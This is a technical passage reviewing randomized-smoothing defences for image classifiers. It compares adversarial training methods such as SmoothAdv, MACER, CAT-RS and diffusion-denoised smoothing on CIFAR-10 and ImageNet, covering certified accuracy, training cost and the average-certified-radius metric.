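The re-evaluation is also relevant to the swapped attack labels in those tables. Jeong and Shin list the published classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 2$ as a PGD model and measure 53% clean accuracy. This is close to the low clean accuracies in the rows with PGD-like results and well below the 60% or more in the rows with DDN-like results.

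### Accuracy by radius

The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, using full-test-set results from the three later papers. All accuracies are in percent.

| Radius | Noise only | SmoothAdv, ε = 1, m = 8 | SmoothAdv, ε = 2, m = 2 | MACER | Consistency, λ = 10 | Consistency, λ = 20 | SmoothMix, one-step variant | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.7 | 65.3 | 53.1 | 64.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.8 | 62.3 |
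| 0.25 | 54.9 | 57.8 | 49.2 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 53.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| 0.5 | 42.8 | 49.9 | 44.9 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 48.7 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.75 | 32.5 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 43.2 | 43.4 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| 1.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 37.2 | 34.8 | 36.2 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 38.5 |
| 1.25 | 14.1 | 26.0 | 33.2 | 27.6 | 29.5 | 32.7 | 31.7 | 32.7 |
| 1.5 | 8.3 | 19.5 | 29.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 25.7 | 27.1 |
| 1.75 | 3.9 | 12.9 | 24.0 | 12.6 | 16.1 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 20.6 |
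| ACR | 0.525 | 0.684 | 0.717 | 0.691 | 0.720 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.757 |

MACER and SmoothAdv with $\epsilon = 1$ are within 2 points of each other at every radius. SmoothAdv with $\epsilon = 2$ has clean accuracy 12 points lower than with $\epsilon = 1$, but it beats all the other methods at the three largest radii. CAT-RS leads at those radii in Jeong, Kim and Shin's table because the table includes SmoothAdv only with $\epsilon = 1$.

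The other methods might match SmoothAdv at large radii if they were tuned for them. Raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 20 in consistency regularisation moves its results in the same direction as a larger budget does in SmoothAdv, but SmoothAdv loses more clean accuracy. With $\lambda = 20$, consistency regularisation has 6 points more clean accuracy than SmoothAdv with $\epsilon = 2$, and its certified accuracy at radius 1.25 is only half a point lower.

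A user would normally also choose the noise level to suit the radius, so the following table gives each method's best accuracy over $\sigma$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.00, again on the full test set.

| Radius | SmoothAdv | MACER | Consistency | SmoothMix | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 65.6 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 55.8 | 58.1 | 57.9 | 58.8 |
| 0.75 | 47.5 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 47.7 | 48.2 |
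| 1.0 | 37.2 | 34.8 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 38.5 |
| 1.25 | 33.2 | 27.6 | 32.7 | 31.7 | 32.7 |
| 1.5 | 29.1 | 23.4 | 27.0 | 25.7 | 27.1 |
| 1.75 | 24.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 20.2 | 22.0 |
| 2.0 | 18.4 | 17.4 | 16.6 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| 2.25 | 15.9 | 14.5 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 16.8 |

CAT-RS leads at five radii, SmoothAdv at three and MACER at one. At radii of 0.5 and above, no method beats SmoothAdv by more than 2 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so CAT-RS's lead at the largest radii and SmoothAdv's lead at 1.25 are both uncertain.

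The table probably omits SmoothAdv's best setting for radius 0.25. Salman and colleagues reached 73% at this radius in the final version of their paper, most likely with $\sigma = 0.12$, a noise level that none of the four later papers tested. The newer methods might gain as much from it.

The methods are also close on ImageNet. These are Jeong, Kim and Shin's results for $\sigma = 1.00$, from 500 images.

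| Radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 0.875 |
| Consistency | 41 | 37 | 32 | 28 | 24 | 21 | 17 | 14 | 0.982 |
| SmoothAdv, 1 PGD step | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 1.040 |
| SmoothMix | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | 17 | 1.047 |
| CAT-RS | 44 | 38 | 35 | 31 | 27 | 24 | 20 | 17 | 1.071 |

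With a single attack step, SmoothAdv comes within 3% of the best average certified radius (ACR). The only gap larger than 2 points is the 4-point gap in clean accuracy, which amounts to only about 20 images.

Zhai and colleagues report an ACR of 1.008 for MACER at this noise level and 1.003 for SmoothAdv. Their SmoothAdv accuracies match the table at every radius they list, but their SmoothAdv ACR is lower than 1.040, so they may have computed ACR differently. It is therefore not safe to compare their ACRs with those in the later papers.

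### Training time

Two of the papers report training times on CIFAR-10. Zhai and colleagues used a P100 graphics card and $\sigma = 0.25$, while Jeong and Shin used a TITAN X and $\sigma = 0.5$. The table also lists the number of forward and backward passes per image in each epoch. The last row has no measured time because neither group trained SmoothAdv with two steps.

| Method | Passes | Hours, P100 | Hours, TITAN X |
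|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Consistency, m = 2 | 2 | | 8.7 |
| SmoothMix, m = 2, T = 4 | about 12 | | |
| MACER, m = 16 | 16 | 61.6 | 14.1 |
| CAT-RS, m = 4, T = 4 | up to 24 | | |
| SmoothAdv, m = 2, T = 10 | 22 | | 23.1 |
| SmoothAdv, m = 8, T = 10 | 88 | 82.9 | |
| SmoothAdv, m = 2, T = 2 | 6 | | |

MACER's 61.6 hours of training covered 440 epochs, compared with 150 for SmoothAdv. Zhai and colleagues also trained MACER for 150 epochs, which took 21 hours. At $\sigma = 0.25$, this shorter run reached an ACR of 0.531 on their 500 images, slightly below SmoothAdv's 0.538. They conclude that MACER can match SmoothAdv in a quarter of the time.

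That conclusion depends on comparing MACER with the slowest SmoothAdv setting in the grid. In the original tables, two PGD steps with two noise samples gave the same average certified accuracy as ten steps with eight samples, and required 6 passes instead of 88. At the P100's speed, the two-step run would take about 8 hours, less than half as long as the short MACER run. This estimate is based on the pass count, which accurately predicts MACER's time per epoch (16 times that of noise-only training) but is somewhat too high for SmoothAdv with ten steps and eight samples (88 times predicted, 63 measured).

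The claim is weaker still at $\sigma = 0.5$, where Zhai and colleagues list the same 82.9 hours for SmoothAdv even though the classifier they describe used two noise samples instead of eight. With a quarter of the passes, training should take roughly a quarter of the time, about the same as MACER's 21 hours.

A more certain advantage of consistency regularisation is that it needs only 2 passes, a third of what SmoothAdv needs with two attack steps and two noise samples, and has no attack settings to tune. One-step SmoothAdv with one noise sample would also take 2 passes, but none of these comparisons included it on CIFAR-10.

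SmoothAdv's settings also transfer less well between networks than those of consistency regularisation. A budget of 2 was best on ResNet-110, but when Jeong and Shin switched to the smaller ResNet-20, it gave an ACR of 0.682, below the 0.692 for a budget of 1. Consistency regularisation reached 0.699 on ResNet-20 with $\lambda$ unchanged at 20.

### Later evidence on the number of steps

An experiment with SmoothMix's own attack comes closest to a later test of step count. Jeong, Park and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits at $\sigma = 1.00$ and varied the number of steps while keeping their total length at 8. The results hardly changed, and even a single step of length 8 lowered ACR only slightly. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples for smoothed classifiers may be easier to find than expected, and recommended using few steps to save time.

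This result agrees with the SmoothAdv grid, where PGD's total step length is also fixed for a given budget and extra steps barely help. The support is only indirect because SmoothMix has no budget, trains on different labels and, in this experiment, used a much easier dataset. The result also provides no evidence about DDN, whose perturbation length depends on the number of steps.

In a second experiment on the same digits, Jeong, Park and colleagues limited the perturbation to a length of 2, 4, 6 or 8. SmoothMix worked best with no limit. For SmoothAdv, which keeps the original label on the perturbed image, a larger limit clearly lowers clean accuracy. How far the attack should go therefore depends on which label the training method gives the perturbed image.

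### Does average certified radius favour easy images?

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that average certified radius (ACR) has misled research on training methods. They reviewed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those ten based the claim on ACR alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

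Their main objection is that a training method can raise ACR by perfecting its results on easy images while neglecting hard ones, because $\Phi^{-1}$ grows steeply as its input approaches 1. With $\sigma = 1$, raising the share of correct noisy copies from 99% to 99.9% increases an image's radius from 2.3 to about 3.0. Raising the share from 0% to 76% on another image adds about the same amount to ACR, and an improvement that stays below 50% adds nothing.

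In an extreme case, a classifier that always returns the same class can have a higher ACR than one that classifies the whole test set correctly. Suppose the test set has two equally common classes and $\sigma = 1$. The constant classifier gets half the images right, each with the largest radius that sampling allows, so its ACR is about 1.9 with 100,000 samples. A classifier that gets 90% of noisy copies right on every image classifies the whole test set correctly, but its ACR is only about 1.27. With 100 samples, the constant classifier has the lower ACR, 0.750 against 0.756, so the ranking can also depend on the number of samples used for certification.

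With ten classes, the constant classifier is much less of a problem because it gets only a tenth of the images right. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, its ACR would be about 0.19, well below the 0.525 for noise augmentation. But training can produce one. When Jeong and Shin raised $\lambda$ to 40 on handwritten digits, accuracy was 11.3% at every radius, and ACR was still 0.432.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether neglecting hard images is enough to raise ACR. They started from noise augmentation, discarded hard images during training, sampled easy ones more often and searched for difficult noise to add to them. This gave the highest ACR so far on CIFAR-10, without trying to make the classifier robust on all images.

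To see whether existing methods do something similar, they measured the average size of the training gradient on easy images (those with more than half of their noisy copies classified correctly) and on hard ones. The easy-to-hard ratio was 0.45 for noise augmentation, 0.78 for consistency regularisation, 0.99 for SmoothMix, 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS. The high value for CAT-RS is expected, since Jeong, Kim and Shin designed it to demand less of hard images. The other values don't follow ACR closely, since SmoothAdv has a higher ratio than consistency regularisation but a lower ACR. They measured the gradients on trained networks, so the ratios may have been different earlier in training.

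Sun and colleagues' claim that every such method sacrifices hard images is a little too broad. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$, MACER has 79.5% clean accuracy and SmoothMix has 77.1%, compared with 76.6% for noise augmentation. In the ImageNet table above, CAT-RS is at least as good as noise augmentation at every radius. But at higher noise levels on CIFAR-10, all the methods lose clean accuracy.

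ACR is a defensible summary for users who care about large radii, as long as accuracy by radius is reported with it. Jeong, Park and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that a gain in clean accuracy often adds little to ACR, and they used certified accuracy to distinguish two methods with nearly equal ACRs. Sun and colleagues propose replacing ACR with the distribution, over the test set, of the share of votes for the correct class, from which readers can calculate certified accuracy at any radius.

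The criticism applies to SmoothAdv as much as to its successors. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the classifier with $\epsilon = 2$ has a higher ACR than the one with $\epsilon = 1$, although it misclassifies 12% more of the test set. The classifier with $\epsilon = 1$ is the better choice for a radius of 0.5, where its certified accuracy is 5 points higher. For a radius of 1.5, $\epsilon = 2$ is better by nearly 10 points. Similarly, CAT-RS has the largest ACR of the methods at every noise level, but it is not the best choice at every radius.

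### Smoothing methods since 2025

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) changes the smoothing procedure as well as the training. Using one noise level for all inputs forces a trade-off between performance at small and large radii. Jeong, Park and colleagues had proved that letting the noise level vary can ruin the guarantee in high dimensions, even if it differs only slightly between an image and its perturbed version. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* avoids this by keeping the noise level constant within each certified region, and proves that the certificate then remains valid. It reports strong results at both small and large radii with modest extra computation.

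The same framework can direct inputs to different existing smoothed classifiers, each suited to part of the range of radii. SmoothAdv classifiers seem natural candidates because their best noise level and budget change so much with the radius. Such a system would depend less on finding one training setting that does well on average.

Lin and colleagues go further by training without noise. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their 2026 method certifies more than standard randomized smoothing and cuts the computation per input by nearly a factor of ten. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, the speedup reached 494 times. Standard smoothing is a much easier baseline to beat than SmoothAdv, so these gains do not show that adversarial training is unnecessary.

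## Extra data, pretrained models and denoisers

Training SmoothAdv classifiers on more images raises certified accuracy at small radii, but hardly at all at large ones. Later work instead put a pretrained denoiser in front of the classifier, which also helped mostly at small radii. Larger gains at large radii came in 2025, when researchers used adversarial training again, this time to fine-tune the classifier behind a denoiser.

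### SmoothAdv with more images

In 2019 Salman and colleagues tried two sources of extra images for CIFAR-10. The first was ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They pretrained ResNet-110 networks on it using SmoothAdv with only two PGD steps and one noise sample. They then replaced the 1,000-class output layer with a ten-class one and fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, with two to ten PGD steps and one to eight noise samples.

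The second source was a set of 500,000 unlabelled images from Carmon and colleagues. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled them, and SmoothAdv then trained a classifier on a random mix of mini-batches from CIFAR-10 and the new set. This method, called self-training, used one noise sample and two to ten PGD steps. None of the experiments with extra data used DDN.

The table gives the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent.

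| Radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 29 | 18 | 16 |
| Pretraining | 80 | 62 | 52 | 38 | 30 | 19 | 16 |
| Self-training | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 | 29 | 19 | 17 |
| Both | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 | 29 | 18 | 16 |

The gain is 7 or 8 points at radius 0.25 and about 4 at 0.75. From radius 1.0 onwards it is at most 2 points, a difference that could arise by chance between two similar training runs. Using both sources is hardly better than using one.

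Certifying a radius of 2.0 at $\sigma = 1.00$ requires the classifier to give the same label to 97.7% of the noisy copies, slightly less than the 98.1% required for a radius of 0.25 at $\sigma = 0.12$. But the noise is much larger at $\sigma = 1.00$, where its typical length on a CIFAR-10 image is 55, compared with 7 at $\sigma = 0.12$.

Under heavy noise, extra images may fail to help because the noise destroys so much of a small image that no amount of training would recover its class, or because the network is too small or trained too briefly to learn from them. ResNet-110 has only about 1.7 million parameters, and heavy noise already makes its training set hard to memorise, so it may have had little overfitting for new data to reduce. Clean accuracy is consistent with both explanations. With the extra images, it rose from 85% to about 90% for the classifiers that did best at radius 0.25,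 but fell from 44% to 41% or 42% for those that did best at radius 2.0.

Later results indicate that noisy images contain more information than Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-110 had learned to use. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) cleaned noisy CIFAR-10 images with a denoiser before classifying them. At $\sigma = 1.00$, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier recognised 54% of noisy images after their most thorough denoising procedure. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier, which was trained on noise, reached only 47% at the same noise level, even with a majority vote.

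### Denoising before classification

In 2020 Salman and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing, which builds the base classifier from two networks. A denoiser $D$ removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier $h$ labels the result:

$$f(x+\eta) = h\left(D(x+\eta)\right).$$

The usual certificate applies, and the denoiser only has to handle Gaussian noise, a much more familiar problem than removing an attacker's perturbation.

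Denoisers are usually trained to minimise the squared distance between $D(x+\eta)$ and $x$, which rewards accurate pixel values whether or not they matter for the class. Salman and colleagues therefore also tried a stability loss, the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the denoised image and its prediction on the clean one. The classifier stays fixed during this training, but the gradient passes through it. The researchers could not inspect the networks behind commercial image services, so for those they trained the denoiser against substitute classifiers.

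On CIFAR-10, with full access to the classifier, denoised smoothing came within 4 points of noise augmentation at every radius from 0.25 to 1.5. Without access, accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 41% to 20%. On ImageNet the method was much weaker, with 33% at radius 0.5 and 14% at 1.0, compared with 52% and 39% for noise augmentation. Training from scratch with the stability loss had worked best on CIFAR-10 but required too much compute on ImageNet, which may explain part of the gap. SmoothAdv outperformed denoised smoothing by an even wider margin than noise augmentation did.

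### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise at many different levels. Diffusion models expect an image in the form $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls as the noise increases. Dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ gives the form that smoothing uses, with

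$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The procedure finds the diffusion model's timestep whose $\alpha$ matches the noise level, rescales the noisy image, denoises it once and passes it to the classifier. Generating an image normally takes many denoising steps, each of which adds a little fresh noise. Using many steps here makes correct classification harder, because the model fills in sharp details that were not in the original, sometimes from another class. A single step gives a blurrier image that is easier to classify correctly.

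Training a denoiser on many noise levels improves its results even at a single level, which helps explain why diffusion models do better than denoisers built for one level. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$. A classifier correctly classified 60% of images cleaned by a model trained on that level alone, 68% with a model trained on three levels and 72% with one trained on the full range.

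The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. All figures come from Carlini and colleagues, who took each method's best result over $\sigma$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.00. The parameter counts include the denoiser. ViT is a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images.

| Method | Parameters | Extra images | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 1.7 million | no | 67.4 | 57.6 | 47.8 | 38.3 |
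| SmoothAdv, more data | 1.7 million | yes | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| Diffusion, Wide-ResNet | 86 million | no | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Same, fine-tuned | 86 million | no | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Diffusion, ViT | 137 million | yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Same, fine-tuned | 137 million | yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

When neither model uses extra images, the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet scores 9 points higher than SmoothAdv at radius 0.25 and 2 points lower at radius 1.0. At the two smaller radii, it does about as well as SmoothAdv with extra data. So a larger pipeline can replace hundreds of thousands of additional images, at least for small perturbations.

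The table understates SmoothAdv at radius 0.25 because it leaves out $\sigma = 0.12$. Salman and colleagues' 81% must come from that noise level, since their best result at the other three is 74.9%. Their network is about eighty times smaller than the fine-tuned ViT, which reaches 79.3%. A diffusion pipeline might well do better at $\sigma = 0.12$ and would not need a new denoiser, but Carlini and colleagues did not report results at that level.

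Fine-tuning here means training the classifier on images that have been noised and then denoised, without any attack. For the Wide-ResNet, it adds 6 points at radius 0.25 and 10 at radius 1.0. Unlike extra data, it helps most where the noise is heaviest, because heavily denoised images look least like the classifier's original training images.

On ImageNet, SmoothAdv used a ResNet-50 with about 26 million parameters, while the diffusion pipeline combined a 552-million-parameter denoiser with a 305-million-parameter classifier trained on additional images.

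| Radius (ImageNet) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 56 | 45 | 38 | 28 | 20 |
| Diffusion, no fine-tuning | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The pipeline leads SmoothAdv by 15 points at radius 0.5, roughly ties with it at 1.5 and 2.0, and trails it by 7 points at 3.0. Even where the two tie, the pipeline has much better clean accuracy. At radius 1.5, its classifier gets 77% of unperturbed images right, against 55% for SmoothAdv's.

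Carlini and colleagues attribute the weakness at large radii to invented content in very noisy images, but the smaller number of samples probably contributes too. They used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, while Salman and colleagues used 100,000. At $\sigma = 1.00$, a certificate of radius 3.0 allows at most 3 errors in 10,000 copies but about 100 in 100,000, an error rate three times as high. Some images that failed at radius 3.0 would have passed with more samples.

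Using more samples is slow in such a pipeline. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser and ViT together process 825 images a second on an A100 graphics card, so one certificate from 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. Cohen and colleagues' small network took 15 seconds on 2019 hardware. The thorough denoising procedure mentioned earlier runs the diffusion model 35 times per copy, so it would multiply the denoiser's share of the time by 35.

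### Adversarial training behind a denoiser

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, start from the denoiser's errors. If the model estimates the noise as $\hat\eta$ when it was really $\eta$ (both on the standard scale), the denoised image is

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma(\eta - \hat\eta).$$

The leftover term grows with $\sigma$ and pushes the image away from those the classifier knows. Ordinary fine-tuning gets the classifier used to typical leftovers. Hedayatnia and colleagues look for bad ones:

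1. Draw a noise vector, add it to a training image and denoise the result once.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the noise, through both networks.
3. Move every entry of the noise vector by a fixed amount, up or down, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Denoise the image with its altered noise and train the classifier on the result, leaving the denoiser unchanged.

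They used one attack step on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and also tried two and four on handwritten digits.

The paper presents the objective as new, but it is very close to SmoothAdv with one noise sample, because changing the noise by $\Delta$ moves the noisy image by $\sigma\Delta$, just as moving the clean image by $\sigma\Delta$ would. Unlike one-step PGD, the method uses the signed step of FGSM.

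The step is also long. With a change of 0.1 per entry, the perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ length of $0.1\,\sigma\sqrt{3072}$, which is 1.4, 2.8 and 5.5 at $\sigma = 0.25$, 0.50 and 1.00. SmoothAdv's largest budget on CIFAR-10 was 2, and at $\sigma = 1.00$ accuracy at large radii was still rising at that budget. Making the perturbation proportional to $\sigma$ seems a sensible way to allow larger perturbations at high noise without making them too large at low noise.

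The following table gives the best certified accuracy over three noise levels on CIFAR-10. Both fine-tuned classifiers are ResNet-110 networks whose inputs are denoised by the same diffusion model. The SmoothAdv row repeats the figures for training without extra data.

| Radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, no denoiser | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 29 | 18 | 16 |
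| Fine-tuned on random noise | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 30.2 | 23.0 | 19.0 |
| Fine-tuned on adversarial noise | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 | 36.0 | 27.2 | 22.2 |

The attack does not improve certified accuracy at radius 0.25 but adds 3 to 6 points at the other radii. Clean accuracy changes by less than 3 points at each noise level, whereas SmoothAdv's larger attack budgets reduced it by much more. On ImageNet, with an 87-million-parameter classifier, adversarial noise raised certified accuracy from 68% to 74% at radius 0.5, from 49% to 56% at 1.5 and from 22% to 29% at 3.0.

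Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 500 images on CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet, so an ImageNet accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The gain appears at all six ImageNet radii, but all six comparisons use the same 100 images, so they are weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be.

The comparison with earlier work is less reliable than the one between the two kinds of fine-tuning. At radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the version tuned on random noise reaches 42.8% certified accuracy, while Carlini and colleagues got 36.4% with much the same method and a classifier about twenty times larger. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this 6-point gap, so differences in the fine-tuning or the evaluation may also account for some of the lead over SmoothAdv.

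Their average certified radii (ACRs) are not comparable with those in other papers either. At $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10 they report 1.122, but the area under their accuracy curve is about 0.84. The reported value is consistent with averaging over correctly classified images only. Under the usual definition, ordinary fine-tuning scores about 0.77, close to CAT-RS's 0.757, and adversarial fine-tuning scores clearly higher than both.

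### One step or several

The experiments on handwritten digits give little evidence of how many steps such an attack needs. At $\sigma = 0.5$, accuracy at radius 1.25 was 90.4% with one step, 92.0% with two and 91.0% with four. Each step had the same size and the total perturbation had no cap, so extra steps also allowed a larger perturbation, unlike extra PGD steps in the SmoothAdv grid.

Two rows of the digits table also repeat the same experiment by accident. Both use a one-step attack, one without a limit and the other with each noise entry's change limited to 0.1. The step size was already 0.1, so the limit has no effect and the attacks are identical. Their accuracies still differ by up to 2.2 points, more than the differences between one, two and four steps at radius 1.25. The two rows therefore cannot support the conclusion Hedayatnia and colleagues draw from them, that an unlimited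 attack works best.

Training on a single signed step also risks catastrophic overfitting, but the gains over random noise suggest that no collapse happened here.

### The highest certified accuracies as of 2026

The next table gives the highest figures among the methods discussed so far.

| Dataset and radius | Accuracy | Method | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 81 | SmoothAdv, pretraining and self-training | 10,000 |
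| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 65.5 | Diffusion and ViT, fine-tuned | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 46.6 | Diffusion, adversarial noise | 500 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 27.2 | Diffusion, adversarial noise | 500 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 74 | Diffusion, adversarial noise | 100 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 64 | Diffusion, adversarial noise | 100 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 40 | Diffusion, adversarial noise | 100 |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 29 | Diffusion, adversarial noise | 100 |

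These may not be records. Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the best results at all radii on ImageNet, but their ImageNet table includes only their own method and two versions of Carlini and colleagues'. They did not compare against another diffusion method, by Xiao and colleagues, which *LipNeXt* (2026) mentions. On larger ImageNet samples, the highest figures in Carlini and colleagues' tables are 71.1% at radius 0.5, 54.3% at 1.0, 30.4% at 2.0 and 23.4% at 3.0. The last two are from DRT, a 2021 method for training ensembles.

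GENELLIPS, a newer approach from *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), may already lead on CIFAR-10. Its reported certified accuracy is higher than that of every method in a 2023 benchmark at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, but the benchmark is too old to include adversarial fine-tuning behind a denoiser. On ImageNet, GENELLIPS beats SmoothAdv and every other method except those that use diffusion models. It runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based methods.

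Each entry in the table also uses whichever noise level suits its radius. A deployed system would have to pick one level, or choose a level for each image as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* does. With a diffusion denoiser and a fine-tuned classifier, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* certifies 60.6% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. For speed, it uses consistency regularisation rather than attack-based training to train the component that chooses the noise level.

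*LipNeXt* raises a more basic objection, that the certificates from all of these methods hold only with high probability. At the usual failure rate of 0.001 per image, up to ten false certificates could be expected on the CIFAR-10 test set. *LipNeXt* scales deterministic certificates, which have no such failures, to networks with a billion parameters. Smoothing can lower its failure rate, but only by certifying a smaller radius or running the network on more noisy copies of each image, and a diffusion model makes each copy take more compute.

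SmoothAdv-style training therefore still contributes to the strongest smoothing results, though its form varies. The 81% at radius 0.25 comes from the original method with PGD. Most of the other entries come from a single signed step behind a denoiser, while the 65.5% at radius 0.5 comes from fine-tuning without any attack. None of these results used DDN. Hedayatnia and colleagues did not compare their signed step with an $\ell_2$ attack of the same length, so their gains show that hard noise helps, but not which attack finds it best.
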